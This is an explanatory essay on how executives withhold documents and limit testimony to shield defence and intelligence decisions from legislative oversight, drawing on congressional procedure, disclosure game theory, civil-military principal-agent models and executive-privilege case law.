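# How Executives Restrict Information and Testimony to Shield Strategic Decisions from Legislative Oversight

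## What does a legislature need to know, and who controls it?

Legislative oversight is a legislature's review of how the executive carries out the laws, spends public money and uses its power. "The executive" here means the president or cabinet, the ministries under them and the armed forces. Because the executive fights the wars and tests the weapons that legislators fund, most of the facts legislators need to judge them are in executive files and in the heads of officials. The people under scrutiny therefore decide, at least at first, how much of the evidence to disclose.

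### What oversight is for

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members of Congress and their staff, defines oversight as the review, monitoring and supervision of federal agencies and their activities. The US Constitution has no clause on oversight, but Congress has treated it as implied by its other powers since the 1790s. The Supreme Court agreed in 1927, calling the power of inquiry an essential auxiliary to the power to legislate.

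A legislature needs different information for different decisions. To write or amend a law, members need to know whom an agency applies the current law to, how officials interpret it, and where it fails. To approve spending, they need costs, schedules and results before the vote. They need more to decide whether to consent to war, because they must judge, often within days, the intelligence about the threat, the war's aim and likely cost, and what the military expects to happen next. To remove an official, by impeachment in the United States or by a vote of no confidence in a parliament, they need to establish who knew what and when, the kind of information officials have the most reason to withhold.

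Arguments about access often turn into arguments about purpose. Fisher (2001), in *Congressional Access to Executive Branch Information*, recounts an early one. In 1796 the House of Representatives, the lower chamber of Congress, voted 62 to 37 to ask President George Washington for the instructions he had given to the negotiator of the Jay Treaty with Britain. The treaty needed money, and Edward Livingston, who moved the request, held that the House was free to refuse it. Washington declined. The only ground on which the House might ask for such papers, he replied, was impeachment, and its resolution had not mentioned impeachment. (Some of the papers were hardly secret by then. The committee that Livingston chaired had already read them.)

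President Donald Trump did the same on 20 November 2026, when he signed an executive order, a directive to the executive branch, under which lawmakers may not seek information "without a valid legislative purpose that does not intrude on core Executive functions", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Democrats signal plan to investigate corruption claims against Trump administration* (2026). The order's effect depends largely on how broadly "legislative" is read. Rapallo (2026), in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress*, argues from the Supreme Court's decisions that a demand for information need not serve a particular bill, only some function the Constitution gives to Congress, such as watching how money is spent or whether officials obey the law. On a narrow reading, Congress could ask for little beyond what a draft bill required.

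### Presidents and parliaments

In a presidential system such as America's, voters elect the president and the legislature separately, and department heads do not sit in the legislature. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, Canada's or Germany's, a government holds office because parliament supports it. Ministers usually sit in parliament, where they answer questions in person, and a majority can vote the government out. But that majority ordinarily belongs to the government's own party or coalition, so the legislators with enough votes to force a disclosure are often the ones it would hurt.

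In *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated*, Saideman, Lagassé and Auerswald (2023) used interviews to compare how fifteen democracies oversee their militaries. They found wide differences within each type of political system, although they had expected the type to matter. Only the German Bundestag, a parliament, matched the US Congress for information, interest and influence, while Brazil and Chile, both presidential systems, had weak oversight. Three factors helped to explain the differences: how many committees watch the armed forces, how closely those committees concentrate on defence, and how far the executive controls them.

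Party loyalty can give an American president much of the protection a prime minister has. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress for the two years before the November 2026 elections, and according to The Irish Times, their leaders were generally unwilling to challenge Trump.

### How a committee asks

Legislatures do most of their oversight in committees, each covering a field such as defence or intelligence. In Congress, the majority party almost always has more seats on a committee, and it supplies the chair, who decides when to hold hearings, on what topic and with which witnesses. The senior member from the other party is called the ranking member. Both sides have staff who read documents, draft questions and telephone agencies. The Congressional Research Service counts these informal contacts with agencies among Congress's most effective oversight techniques, although they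 rarely make the news.

Questioning witnesses at an open hearing informs voters as well as members, and lets members extract promises on the record. When the answers involve secrets, a committee can hold a closed hearing, where members may learn more, although they can repeat less of it afterwards. The choice of witness also matters, because a general, a civilian official and an outside expert will give different accounts of a weapons programme. *Called to Testify* (Blankshain, Milonopoulos and Reveron, 2025) points out that whom a committee calls can affect both the substance and the time horizon of security policy.

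Congress gets most of its information by asking for it. A request has no legal force, whoever signs it, but a subpoena is a binding order to testify or hand over documents. A committee can vote to issue one, and many House committees let the chair issue one alone. If the recipient defies it, only the full House can authorise enforcement, as Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), a law firm's guide for clients, explains.

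Members of the minority party can normally only request information. They can propose a subpoena but lack the votes to pass it. Rapallo, who spent more than twenty years as a congressional investigator, has collected the few exceptions. In July 2025 a House subcommittee voted eight to two, against its chair's wishes, to subpoena the Justice Department's file on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A 1928 law also obliges agencies to answer requests from any seven members of the House Oversight Committee or any five of its Senate counterpart. In 2023 the House majority weakened the law with a rule that the chair must be one of the seven.

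A House majority can change the rules to stop the minority from forcing a vote on demands for information. In spring 2025 Democrats, then in the minority, filed resolutions of inquiry about Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had discussed classified air strikes on Yemen in group chats on Signal, a messaging app. A resolution of inquiry is a formal demand by the House for information from the executive. If a committee does not act on one within fourteen "legislative days", the resolution's supporters can force the whole House to take it up. Republicans on the Armed Services Committee wanted to avoid a vote, so the majority passed a rule that counted the five months from 29 April to 30 September as a single legislative day for this purpose. It later extended that period twice.

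Democrats take control of both chambers when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, which gives them subpoena power and authority over federal spending. According to CBS News' *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years*, they could withhold money from the administration's priorities to press officials into testifying.

### How executives restrict information, and why

An executive can withhold documents, limit testimony by deciding which officials appear before a committee and what they may discuss, and suppress leaks by tracing, dismissing or prosecuting the people responsible. It needs all three methods to keep a report's contents from legislators. A committee that cannot get the report may call the engineer who wrote it, and if the ministry keeps the engineer away, someone may still leak a copy.

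The White House moved to control both testimony and documents in one week of November 2026. *White House requires signoff before staffers testify to Congress* (Caputo, 2026) reported on 16 November that the White House counsel, Will Scharf, had sent federal agencies a memorandum barring any employee from agreeing to appear before a congressional committee until two White House offices approve. An executive order of 20 November deals with documents and applies to federal contractors. According to the National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026), these companies must tell the White House about any congressional request concerning their government work. They must also withhold communications that officials determine to be covered by executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep information from Congress or the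 courts. A company that disobeys risks losing its contracts and its eligibility for new ones.

Jamie Raskin, the Democrat who will lead the House Judiciary Committee, says the order has the force of "an inter-office memo". He may be right about the law, but a firm that depends on federal contracts still has a strong reason to obey.

An executive may withhold information for three reasons. Secrecy can protect soldiers, sources or plans. It can also keep advice candid, since advisers grow cautious when they expect to read their own words in the newspaper. And it can hide information that would make the government lose an argument, a vote or an election. The administration used the candour argument for the November order. Attack of the Fanboy's *Trump signs an executive order to restrict contractor response to Congress* quotes its claim that, without a promise of confidentiality, officials would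 be "chilled from sharing sensitive information with contractors". Robert Garcia, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, asked what the White House was trying to hide, and the administration could want to protect candour and also have something to hide.

In 1792, during what is generally considered the first congressional investigation of the executive, Washington's cabinet tried to define which papers a president may withhold. The House wanted papers on General Arthur St. Clair's defeat in a campaign against Native American tribes in Ohio, in which 657 of his 1,400 men were killed. The cabinet agreed that the president should refuse only papers whose disclosure "would injure the public", found none in this case, and released the papers. Fisher stresses that the test was injury to the public, and that it gave rise to the principle that embarrassment to the administration is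 no excuse for withholding papers. But the person who applies the test is also the person who would be embarrassed. In *Overseen or Overlooked?*, Auerswald, Lagassé and Saideman (2025) also worry that civilians in the executive may be tempted to hide problems, and conclude that control of the military is too important to leave to them alone.

An invented case shows how hard it is to tell the motives apart. A defence ministry has developed an interceptor missile and wants money to build three hundred. In trials the missile hit eleven of thirty targets and missed nearly every one that released decoys. The defence committee asks for the test reports before it votes. The minister refuses in a two-sentence letter that cites national security.

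The minister's letter may be honest, since an enemy who read the reports would learn to carry decoys. But the reports also include a memo in which the chief engineer recommends halting production, and if it became public, the next such memo would probably be vaguer. The minister also told parliament last spring that the trials were going well, and publication might end both the programme and the minister's career. The letter would be worded the same way whichever of these reasons mattered most, and the minister may not be sure which one did.

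The committee can learn a little about why a minister is refusing by asking for less. Suppose it offers to hear only the hit rate, behind closed doors, with nothing about decoys and nothing from the engineer. That mostly removes the need to protect advice and makes the security risk much smaller. A minister who still refuses is probably avoiding blame, although security could still be the reason, because an enemy would also want to know that the hit rate was eleven out of thirty.

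### Why strategic decisions are the hard case

A strategic decision is a choice about war, defence, intelligence or a technology of national importance that is hard to reverse. Legislators overseeing these decisions lack much of the help that others give them in ordinary oversight. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators look for problems themselves, from "fire alarms", in which citizens, interest groups or the press notice problems and report them. The Congressional Research Service cites the veterans' hospitals scandal of 2014 as a fire alarm that worked. After journalists and the Department of Veterans Affairs' own inspector general reported that veterans had died while on waiting lists for care, Congress investigated and passed a law.

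The public is unlikely to notice a failed missile trial the way it notices a long waiting list. The few people who see the failure mostly work for the ministry or the manufacturer, and the law may forbid them to talk. Legislatures therefore have to look for problems themselves, through patrols, and many are badly equipped to do so. Saideman and colleagues found that many defence committee members have no access to classified information, and that most of the committees have much smaller staffs than congressional committees.

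The mistakes also take a long time to show. A missile that cannot cope with decoys looks much like one that can until it faces decoys, and by then the money has been spent and the minister may have left office. Even during a war, legislators can wait months for basic facts. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, sits on both the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees. In November 2026, more than eight months into the war against Iran, he still said he wanted to see the target list and to know who had decided to use up tens of billions of dollars' worth of munitions.

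Disclosing strategic information can do real harm, which is seldom true of information about hospital waiting lists. A legislature therefore cannot sensibly demand that everything be made public, and the usual compromise is to tell a few members in confidence. Those members can no longer use the secret in a speech, while colleagues who have not heard it can attack the government freely. Lagassé and Saideman found this in Canada, where competition for votes gives opposition parties a reason to criticize the government's handling of the military loudly, and little reason to become well-informed monitors who have to keep quiet.

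## Why do executives withhold information, and what does theory predict?

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic explanation of official secrecy early in the twentieth century. Officials handle the files every day, so they know more than the politicians who formally direct them, and they widen that gap by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. Secrecy also protects them from criticism, since outsiders can hardly criticize a decision they cannot see.

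Weber accepted that some government work needs secrecy. Harper's, in *Weber* (2009), interprets this as covering diplomacy and military tactics. But Weber argued that officials keep secrets far beyond those fields because secrecy gives them power. They also resist parliament's efforts to get expert knowledge for itself, for instance through a right of inquiry (the power to summon witnesses and papers), because they prefer a parliament that is poorly informed and therefore weak.

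Weber argued that officials welcome parliament's ignorance only as far as it suits their interests. A navy that wants more ships, for example, will readily tell legislators about the enemy's fleet. His theory therefore predicts selective disclosure more than total silence.

Under the Kaiser, the German parliament had no right of inquiry. In a 1918 essay Weber called for one and wanted a minority of members to be able to use it. He expected they would rarely need to, because officials who knew that parliament could investigate them would explain themselves beforehand.

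Weber explains why officials want to keep secrets. How many secrets officials can keep depends on how legislators search for information and what legislators conclude when an official discloses nothing.

### Patrols, alarms and silence

McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress could learn a good deal without frequent police patrols. A patrol, such as the yearly budget hearings cited by the Congressional Research Service, covers only a sample of what an agency does. Fire alarms also take some work, because Congress has to pass the rules that let citizens and interest groups inspect an agency's decisions, accuse it of breaking the law, and seek a remedy in court or from Congress itself.

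A lecture by Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, sets out the assumptions behind McCubbins and Schwartz's argument. Congress can use either patrols or alarms, agencies act as its agents, and members want to be re-elected, so they seek credit and avoid blame. Patrols take members' time and may find only problems that no voter cares about. With alarms, interest groups do most of the monitoring, and members step in where constituents are already angry. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that members would prefer alarms, and that Congress may still control its agencies even if it rarely patrols.

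However, Johnson (2003), in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, cites data from the political scientist Joel Aberbach showing that by the 1970s and 1980s patrols had become more common than responses to alarms, at least in domestic policy. Aberbach's explanation, which still fits the theory, is that voters had lost faith in government after Vietnam and Watergate, so members could win credit by looking for failures.

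Fire-alarm oversight, in which legislators rely on outsiders to report problems, works only if outsiders can see the problems and are free to report them. Suppose a government runs 100 secret programmes and ten are failing. If outsiders can see enough to report eight of the ten, 92 programmes produce no complaint, and two of those, about 2%, are failing. If the government restricts information so tightly that outsiders report only one, 99 programmes produce no complaint, and nine of those, about 9%, are failing. Legislators who go by the number of complaints will think that things have improved, even though the same ten programmes are failing.

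Intelligence comes close to the second case. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Grossman and Simon for *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (2008) that "intelligence is a black box". He said it lacks the journalists, interest groups and academics who watch the rest of government. By contrast, he said, Washington Post reporters had raised the alarm about a failure at the Walter Reed military hospital that the government had not reported to Congress. Reporters covering intelligence usually need a leak. Congress began to examine the National Security Agency's warrantless monitoring of international calls and emails only after The New York Times revealed the programme in 2005.

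In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, the political scientist Amy Zegart counted 25,189 American interest groups in a 2008 directory, only 1,101 of which dealt with foreign policy of any kind. Even companies with money at stake are limited in how they can lobby, since the maker of a classified satellite cannot lobby for it in public the way the maker of a fighter aircraft can.

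Legislators do not seem to make up for the missing alarms with more patrols. Zegart found that the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings in 2005, including secret ones, compared with 77 for the Energy and Commerce Committee and 104 for Foreign Affairs. Zegart admits that hearings are a crude measure. They leave out telephone calls, as well as the operations that officials dropped because they did not want to defend them before a committee, which is the effect Weber hoped for. But nearly all of the more than eighty intelligence officials, legislators and staff interviewed for the study thought oversight was bad and getting worse.

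Legislators who patrol an agency also depend on what it chooses to show them. Mary Sturtevant, then a Senate Intelligence Committee staff member, wrote in 1992 that the committee was "especially reliant on information provided by the very Community we hope to oversee". The Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* quotes her article at length. By Sturtevant's count, about a dozen full-time budget staff in both chambers reviewed programmes worth billions of dollars, and most continuing programmes went unexamined. Mike DeWine, a former senator, complained that intelligence officials answered only if members knew the right questions to ask.

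People who raise alarms have their own interests, and *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) reviews models of the problems this causes. People complain about mistakes that hurt them but not about mistakes that benefit them, so a contractor will complain about losing an order but not about being overpaid. Someone with extreme views may raise the alarm so often that nobody listens. If people cannot check an alarm for themselves, the accused can call it a fake. When an engineer says that a missile fails, the executive can therefore classify the test results instead of silencing the engineer, which leaves legislators to choose between the engineer's word and the minister's.

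### The disclosure game

Withholding evidence also has a drawback for executives, because legislators notice the refusal and can draw conclusions from it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how damaging those conclusions can be. They wrote about sellers and buyers, but their reasoning applies equally to a defence ministry and a legislative committee.

Suppose a policy's quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the executive knows it. The executive can show proof or stay silent, but it cannot forge proof. It wants the legislature's estimate of quality to be as high as possible, since a higher estimate brings more money or votes. Suppose also that disclosure affects the executive only by changing that estimate, and that everyone knows the executive has the evidence.

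Suppose legislators assume that a silent executive's policy is average, with a quality of 0.5. Any executive with a better policy would then disclose proof of its quality. Only policies between 0 and 0.5 would stay hidden, so legislators should lower their estimate to the average of those policies, 0.25. Every executive with a policy above 0.25 would then gain by disclosing. The policies still hidden would average 0.125, and the same reasoning would apply again.

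If executives hid every policy worth less than some cut-off *t*, legislators would value a silent executive's policy at *t*/2, and an executive just under the cut-off would do better by showing its proof. The same argument applies to any cut-off above zero, so every executive discloses except perhaps one with the worst possible policy, who is indifferent. Refusing to show test results therefore amounts to admitting that they are terrible. Economists call this process "unravelling".

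In practice, executives regularly withhold information, so at least one of the assumptions must often be wrong. One assumption is that legislators will punish silence, but a majority from the executive's own party may vote for the policy whatever it privately suspects. Executives can hide bad news even from a suspicious and independent legislature if they could plausibly have no evidence or if disclosure does harm.

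**The executive may have no evidence.** Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, analysed this case in 1985. With probability *q* the executive has no evidence, perhaps because nobody ran the trials, and cannot prove that it has none. Otherwise it knows the quality and discloses any value above a cut-off *t*.

Legislators who meet silence cannot tell which executive they are facing. With probability *q* it has no evidence, and its policy is worth 1/2 on average. With probability (1 − *q*)*t* it has evidence and is hiding it, and its policy is worth *t*/2 on average. Their estimate after silence is the weighted average:

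[*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*t*²/2] ÷ [*q* + (1 − *q*)*t*]

An executive exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between disclosing, which earns an estimate of *t*, and staying silent. So the weighted average must equal *t*. Multiplying out gives

(1 − *q*)*t*² + 2*qt* − *q* = 0

and the positive solution is

*t* = (√*q* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) = √*q*/(1 + √*q*).

If *q* is 0.25, the cut-off is 0.5/1.5, or one third, so an executive that has evidence hides it whenever the policy falls in the worst third. A quarter of executives are silent because they have no evidence, and another quarter (three quarters times one third) because they are hiding it. The policy's average value is 1/2 in the first group and 1/6 in the second. Since the groups are equal in size, the average over both is 1/3, which matches the cut-off.

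Even if the chance that an executive has no evidence is only 1% (*q* = 0.01), the cut-off is 1/11, so an executive that has evidence can still hide the worst 9% of results. Executives therefore have a reason to keep few records and to avoid commissioning studies that might go badly. A committee can reduce *q* by first finding out whether the evidence exists, for example by asking for a list of the trials before asking for the results. This would also help executives that really have no evidence. They deserve an estimate of 1/2 but get 1/3 in the example, because others with bad results also claim to have none.

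**Disclosure may do harm.** In 1983 another accounting theorist, Robert Verrecchia, gave disclosure a cost, *c*, measured on the same scale as quality. The executive always has the evidence, and everyone knows it. If it discloses a policy of quality *t*, it ends up with *t* − *c*. If everything below *t* stays hidden, silence is worth *t*/2. At the cut-off the two are equal:

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*.

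With *c* = 0.2, the executive hides every policy below 0.4, which is the worst 40%. Once *c* reaches 0.5, the executive discloses nothing.

For defence and intelligence, *c* includes the harm that disclosure would do to security, and the executive is usually the one that estimates it. Suppose the true cost is 0.05. If legislators know this, the executive hides only the worst 10% of policies, and legislators value a silent executive's policy at 0.05. Now suppose the executive convinces them that the cost is 0.2. They expect even fairly good policies to stay hidden, so they value a silent executive's policy at 0.2. The executive's true cost is still 0.05, so it now discloses only policies above 0.25. It hides the worst quarter instead of the worst tenth, and legislators think better of the policies it hides. An executive whose policy has a quality of 0.6 loses nothing by the exaggeration, because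 it discloses either way.

Sensible legislators would expect executives to exaggerate the harm from disclosure and would discount the claim, but they can seldom tell by how much, because the evidence of harm is often secret too. They can ask someone independent to estimate the harm, or reduce it by reading the reports in a secure room instead of demanding publication. If secure reading lowers *c* from 0.2 to 0.05, and both sides know it, the hidden share falls from 40% to 10%.

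### Soldiers and their overseers

The disclosure game treats the executive as one well-informed person. But a defence minister depends on officers who know more than the minister does, and some of the information a legislature lacks never reached the minister either. Scholars of civil-military relations disagree about how closely civilian leaders need to monitor the armed forces.

In his 1957 book *The Soldier and the State*, Samuel Huntington argued for trusting the military profession. Civilians set the aims, and officers stay out of politics in return for wide autonomy over military matters. *About Face* (Swain, 2014) describes two of Huntington's examples, George Washington handing his command back to Congress after the War of Independence and General William T. Sherman refusing to run for office. If soldiers have absorbed this code, legislators can approve the budget without inspecting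 every trial.

But someone has to decide what counts as a military matter. In the Korean War, President Harry Truman regarded his limits on the fighting as policy, but General Douglas MacArthur openly challenged them. A general can also honestly believe that a disappointing weapons test is a technical question for professionals, while a legislator sees it as the reason to stop funding the weapon.

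In *Armed Servants* (2003), Peter Feaver assumed less virtue among officers. He treated civilians as a principal who delegates a task to the military, an agent that usually knows more about it. The civilians first decide how closely to monitor, knowing that inspections take time and money. The officers then choose between "working", doing the job as the civilians want, and "shirking", doing it as the military prefers. Even a hard-working general can shirk in this sense, for instance by carrying out an order in a way that closes off the civilians' next choice. If civilians discover the shirking, they decide whether to punish it, often by taking away some of the military's freedom.

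Officers therefore compare what they would gain by shirking with the punishment they expect:

expected punishment = chance of detection × chance of punishment if detected × severity

In a hypothetical example, the officers gain 10 from shirking and lose 40 if punished. With light monitoring, civilians detect one case in five and punish half of the cases they detect. The expected punishment is 0.2 × 0.5 × 40 = 4, less than the gain from shirking, so the officers shirk. If closer monitoring raises the chance of detection to 0.8, the expected punishment rises to 16, and they work. But if the civilians hate confrontation and punish only a fifth of the cases they detect, the expected punishment falls to 6.4, and the officers shirk despite the close monitoring.

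A ministry deciding how frank to be with a legislature can make the same calculation. Withholding documents lowers the chance of detection, and a loyal majority in the legislature means the ministry has little to fear if it is caught. The majority may be the bigger advantage, because a committee can uncover a failure and then find that other legislators will not act.

### When the overseers disagree

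Feaver's simple model has one civilian principal, but the American military answers to both the president and Congress. Deborah Avant argued in 1994 that this matters most when the two want different things from the military. They may then also differ over how to monitor and reward it, and a service can gain freedom by taking its case to whichever is more sympathetic.

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Harnly (2021), an Air Force officer, tested that prediction on three disputes involving the US Air Force. Harnly separated the advice stage, when a service tries to get the policy it wants, from the implementation stage. The service has less discretion in carrying out the policy when the law is specific, immediate, lasting and easy to enforce.

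In 2013 the Air Force needed to cut its budget and proposed retiring the A-10, a ground-attack aircraft, which it expected would save $4.2 billion by 2019. President Barack Obama agreed, but 33 members of the relevant congressional committees, most of them with air bases in their states or districts, wrote to object. Congress banned the retirement in the annual defence law and was still renewing the ban eight years later.

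The Air Force, which would have to give up part of its work, initially opposed a separate military service for space, as did most members of Congress. But President Donald Trump wanted one. He set up a joint space command in December 2018 and then ordered the Pentagon to draft a plan for the new service. Congress changed its position and created the Space Force in December 2019. The law was short and vague, so the Air Force had a great deal of freedom in building the new service.

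The third dispute was over women flying in combat. By Harnly's account, the Air Force's chief of staff was the only one of the four service chiefs to support repeal of the legal ban, and Congress repealed it in 1991. But the new law allowed women to fly in combat without requiring the services to let them. President George H. W. Bush asked for a commission, which recommended keeping women out of combat flying, and the Defense Department followed that recommendation. Women who had trained on fighters could only teach other pilots until President Bill Clinton ordered the services to open combat flying to women in 1993. The Air Force would have preferred a stricter law that also bound the president.

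These cases refute the claim that a service always gains when its overseers disagree. They cannot show how often it gains, because two of the three were chosen for seeming likely to contradict the theory (Harnly 2024, *More Isn't Always Better*, the full version of the study). The outcomes depended most on which branch had the legal power to decide. Congress could save the A-10 because it controls funding and writes the law.

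All three disputes were also largely public. Members of Congress knew where the A-10s were based and how many voters worked there. Avant's prediction may well be more accurate for secret programmes, because a service can give each branch a different account only if the two branches do not share what they have been told.

Overseers can fail even when they agree. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) models two committees that both want a project done efficiently. Each can pay for an audit, and both will see the results. Suppose an audit costs 8 and is worth 6 to each committee. The audit is worth doing because its total benefit is 12, but neither committee will pay 8 to get 6, and each waits for the other. Better auditing methods can make this worse, because each committee then has more to gain by leaving the work to the other.

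Congress has made cooperation on intelligence unusually hard by letting its intelligence committees see secrets but leaving the budget to appropriations committees that mostly do not see them. Grossman and Simon report that intelligence officials much prefer dealing with the appropriations committees. Gibson (2017), in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight*, calls this kind of behaviour forum shopping and argues that the United States has too many overseers, pointing out that one scandal after another has happened while several of them were watching.

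The record of scandals is weak evidence that having more overseers weakens oversight. Congress tends to add overseers after each scandal, so the next one will happen under more of them. Abuses also occurred when oversight was light. According to Johnson's history, a few subcommittees received sketchy reports on the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) before 1975, and that year's inquiries uncovered assassination plots, illegal opening of mail and intelligence files on more than a million Americans. The better lesson from Gailmard is to make someone clearly responsible for each audit.

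### What secrecy is good for

Secrecy protects candid advice, like the engineer's memo about the interceptor missile, and it can also protect good decisions. Cameron and Gordon describe what economists call pandering. When voters can see a decision immediately but its results only much later, a politician has a reason to choose what looks good. For example, a president might know that bombing an empty training camp will achieve nothing, while quiet police work might stop the next attack. If the public is watching, the president may bomb the camp anyway. Hiding the choice for a while reduces that temptation. But the argument doesn't support hiding the results too, because voters could then never reward the president for the police work.

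Secrecy also lets governments act quickly. In 1788 Alexander Hamilton defended having a single president partly by arguing that one person can act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch". Consultation takes time, and every extra person who knows a plan might reveal it. If each member of Congress had an independent 1% chance of leaking, telling eight members would carry about an 8% risk, and telling all 535 would make a leak almost certain. This risk is a good reason to tell few people before a raid, but it doesn't justify withholding the information for years afterwards.

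Secrecy can be very valuable in bargaining. If a government demands a withdrawal of 100 kilometres but would accept 60, an enemy who reads its negotiators' instructions will offer only 60. Most of that value disappears once both sides sign, but George Washington thought some of it remains. He refused to give the House the instructions for the Jay Treaty even though the treaty was already complete, arguing that publishing what a government had been ready to concede would hurt it in later negotiations.

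### Oversight after the event

Michael Colaresi describes a "secrecy dilemma" in his 2014 book *Democracy Declassified*, according to a description of the book on NetGalley, a book-trade site. Secrecy is useful against rivals, but whoever decides what to conceal from a rival can also conceal corruption or incompetence from citizens. Citizens who know this may stop believing what their government tells them about threats, including real ones. Colaresi argues that democracies can keep secrets from their enemies now and let overseers examine them later, because the need for a secret usually fades.

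Colaresi argues that if leaders know the legislature can open the files later, this should deter some abuse while the files are still closed. It should also give the public a reason to support a policy it cannot yet inspect, because an honest government risks less than a dishonest one by accepting later review. In Verrecchia's terms, waiting lowers *c*, because a battle plan whose disclosure would have led to deaths last year may be harmless ten years from now.

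The threat of punishment for abusing secrecy has to be believable. Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* applies the argument to the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the CIA's torture of prisoners after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Colaresi's examples of presidents who were punished politically for abusing secrecy are Richard Nixon, who resigned over Watergate, and Ronald Reagan, who lost popularity and some of his power to pass laws over the secret arms sales of the Iran-Contra affair. Both were still in office when the facts came out, and a president who expects to have left by then has less to fear. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee that wrote the torture report, thought a future president could bring back the CIA's methods.

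Later review also needs legislators who want to carry it out. Helga Hernes, who once headed the Norwegian parliament's oversight committee, wrote in a review of the book that in every democracy many politicians and citizens would rather not know about covert operations, and that the few who do know have to bear the responsibility. Johnson records that in 1973 CIA director James Schlesinger tried to give Senator John Stennis, one of the agency's main overseers, a full account of its operations abroad. Stennis replied, "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know!"

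## On what grounds may an executive refuse to hand over documents?

A legislator who wants information usually starts by asking for documents. When American presidents refuse to give them to Congress, they invoke executive privilege. The Constitution does not mention this privilege, and the courts said little about it before the 1970s. Presidents developed it through their own refusals, which is why lawyers still argue about what George Washington did in the 1790s.

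Many of the examples come from two lists in the Office of Legal Counsel's *History of Refusals by Executive Branch Officials to Provide Information* (1982). The office, part of the Justice Department, issues legal opinions that generally bind the executive branch. The first list, from December 1982, covers refusals that presidents personally ordered. The second, from January 1983, covers refusals by attorneys general and other officials over law enforcement, security and personnel investigations. Both lists give the executive's own interpretation of history, and the office compiled them to show that refusals had precedents. It left out what it called "countless examples of full disclosure", but included some facts that do not help its case.

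### From harm to candour

During the St. Clair inquiry of 1792, Washington's cabinet agreed that the executive should refuse papers whose disclosure would injure the public. It also agreed on two points that were more useful to later presidents. The executive would "exercise a discretion" in deciding which papers those were, and neither the House nor its committees could demand papers directly from a department head. Thomas Jefferson, the secretary of state, then persuaded committee members to go through the president. On 4 April the House accepted this procedure by asking Washington for papers "of a public nature", which it received.

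Washington went further in 1796, when he denied that the House had any right to the Jay Treaty's negotiating papers outside an impeachment. He had already given them to the Senate, which had to approve the treaty. The office's list records that the House debated this for a month and "took no action", but a footnote adds that the House passed two resolutions, one declaring that it did not have to explain why it wanted information.

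The office also quotes James Madison, then a leading member of the House. Madison accepted that a president could withhold information too sensitive to disclose at the time, but he objected to Washington's broader claim. The difference still matters because someone can check a claim of harm against the document, and the claim may lapse when the danger passes. A president can withhold even harmless papers if Congress has no right to ask for them.

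Early Congresses often avoided the question by writing an exception into their requests. In 1807 the House asked President Jefferson for information about Aaron Burr's alleged conspiracy against the Union, except anything that the public welfare required him to keep secret. Jefferson withheld the names of most of the suspects. The legal scholar Raoul Berger later argued that Jefferson was relying on the House's permission rather than a power of his own. The office replied that the exception could equally show that Congress recognized the privilege. Its list also quotes Abraham Sofaer, a law professor and later a judge, who found that early presidents usually complied when Congress asked for information they had withheld. Their record doesn't show whether they had a right to refuse, because they seldom had to insist on one.

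Dwight Eisenhower made a different kind of claim in 1954. Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was hunting for communists in the government, had turned on the Army, and a Senate subcommittee was holding hearings on the dispute. On 17 May Eisenhower ordered the defense secretary to stop employees from testifying or handing over documents about their advice to one another on official matters. He wrote that officials had to be "completely candid" with each other. The rule applied regardless of who would benefit from disclosure, so it covered harmless advice as well as harmful advice.

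In *The Executive's Privilege*, Shaub (2020) finds relatively little basis in earlier history for a general privilege protecting internal advice. Presidents had mostly withheld papers about foreign affairs, the military and criminal investigations. The Eisenhower administration seems to have coined the term "executive privilege". In 1971 Senator J. William Fulbright said the privilege had begun as an honourable attempt to protect officials from McCarthy, but the cure had proved "as deadly as the disease".

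### What the courts have decided

Richard Nixon secretly recorded conversations in the White House. The tapes became evidence in the Watergate affair, in which his administration covered up its links to a burglary at the Democratic Party's offices. Congress and a special prosecutor both went to court for tapes, but only the prosecutor won.

In *Senate Select Committee v. Nixon* (1974), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a Senate committee seeking five tapes had to show that they were "demonstrably critical to the responsible fulfillment" of its work, and that it had not done so. The House Judiciary Committee already had the tapes for its impeachment inquiry, Nixon had published transcripts, and the senators could not name a legislative decision that depended on hearing the recordings. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Claims of Executive Privilege* stresses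 how unusual these facts were, and argues that the executive reads too much into the case when it treats oversight as less important than lawmaking.

Two months later, in *United States v. Nixon*, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the prosecutor's subpoena for tapes and documents. It held that executive privilege has a basis in the Constitution's separation of powers, and that a president's communications with close advisers are presumptively privileged. But the privilege is not absolute, and courts can review claims of it. Nixon's general interest in confidentiality had to give way to a "demonstrated, specific need for evidence in a pending criminal trial".

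The Court left open two questions that arise in a dispute between Congress and a president over a war. Nixon had not claimed that the tapes contained military or diplomatic secrets, and the justices suggested that such secrets might deserve more protection. They also wrote that they were not deciding how to weigh a president's confidentiality against a demand from Congress.

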